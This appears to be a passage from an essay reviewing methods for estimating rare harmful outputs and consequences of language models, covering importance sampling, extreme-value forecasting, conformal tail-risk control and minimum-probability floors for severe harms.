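*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how often a small transformer's top choice for the next token is a given target when the input varies. Methods that search for a triggering input often find none and return an estimate of exactly zero, which is the failure that matters most here. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At the setting that corresponds to an established loss, a tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4. When they penalized underestimates heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could beat their own more accurate one, and they describe its bias as a conservative hedge. The same loss could be used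 to grade a consequence predictor wherever real frequencies are available.

Extreme-value methods instead extrapolate from the worst cases in a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.67 on a log scale, against 2.37 for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5, which is a factor of three or four if the logarithms are natural.

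A developer without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into more likely steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find the worst tenth of responses, look for still worse ones near the prompts that caused them, and repeat. Three steps of 10% each reach events with a probability of 0.1%. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

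All of these methods estimate how often a model writes a certain kind of text, not what happens when somebody acts on it. A model could write dangerous advice once in a billion answers while its ordinary, polite advice regularly harms people in a way that no judge of the text would notice.

### Putting probability back

Developers could apply the same methods to the consequence predictor, treating "the simulated outcome includes a death" as the rare output. They could alter the predictor so that it simulates disasters half the time, then reweight the samples to estimate whether the original gives a death one chance in a thousand or one in a million. That would remove most of the sampling problem, and the cautious rules could use the result. But the estimate only measures the probability the original predictor assigns, which may be wrong. If the original gives a harm zero probability, p(x)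 is 0 and so is the weight, however often the altered version simulates that harm.

A variant that takes less compute is to ask the predictor directly how a piece of advice could lead to a death, and then how likely that is. The hyperinflation forecasts suggest that this could recover some omitted harms, since the models had information about the crises but didn't use it. The method assumes that the predictor can give a sensible probability for a harm once it has identified it, and the same forecasts give reason to doubt this. It also can't recover a harm that the predictor has no information about.

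Extreme-value methods could extrapolate from mild recorded harms to severe ones, assuming that both come from the same process. Data on minor stomach upsets may therefore help estimate the risk of severe ones, but not the risk of a contaminated batch.

Labelled data can correct a predictor without a theory of how the tail behaves. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses labelled data to set a cut-off on machine-generated scores, with a proof that a chosen measure of tail risk stays within a target. The guarantee requires future cases to resemble the labelled ones, and handling changes in the distribution is left to later work. The labelled set may also be too small to include rare harms. If a severe harm follows one answer in 10,000, a set of 1,000 labelled answers has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

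The remaining option is to set a minimum probability for each category of severe harm, whatever the predictor estimates. Suppose records show that one in 2,000 people who change a medicine's dose on their own needs emergency care. The developer could then assign that outcome a probability of at least 0.05% for every answer about changing a dose. If the harm is valued at −5, this lowers the average value of an otherwise good answer from 1 to 0.997, which changes almost nothing. If the harm is valued at −3,000, the average falls to −0.5 and the policy refuses every such question. A minimum probability therefore matters only if the severity scale also gives disasters very large negative values.

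A uniform minimum also leaves the ranking of answers within a category unchanged, because it subtracts the same amount from careful and reckless advice. To separate them, the developer has to tie the minimum to features of the answer, such as whether it names a dose or tells the user to skip the doctor. Refusals need their own minimum wherever refusing can hurt people, or the correction favors refusing.

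The method assumes that someone has listed the right categories, knows roughly how often each harm occurs, and can recognise which answers belong to which category. The list can cover only harms that people have already thought of. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needs no list, but developers cannot compute with its set of world models.
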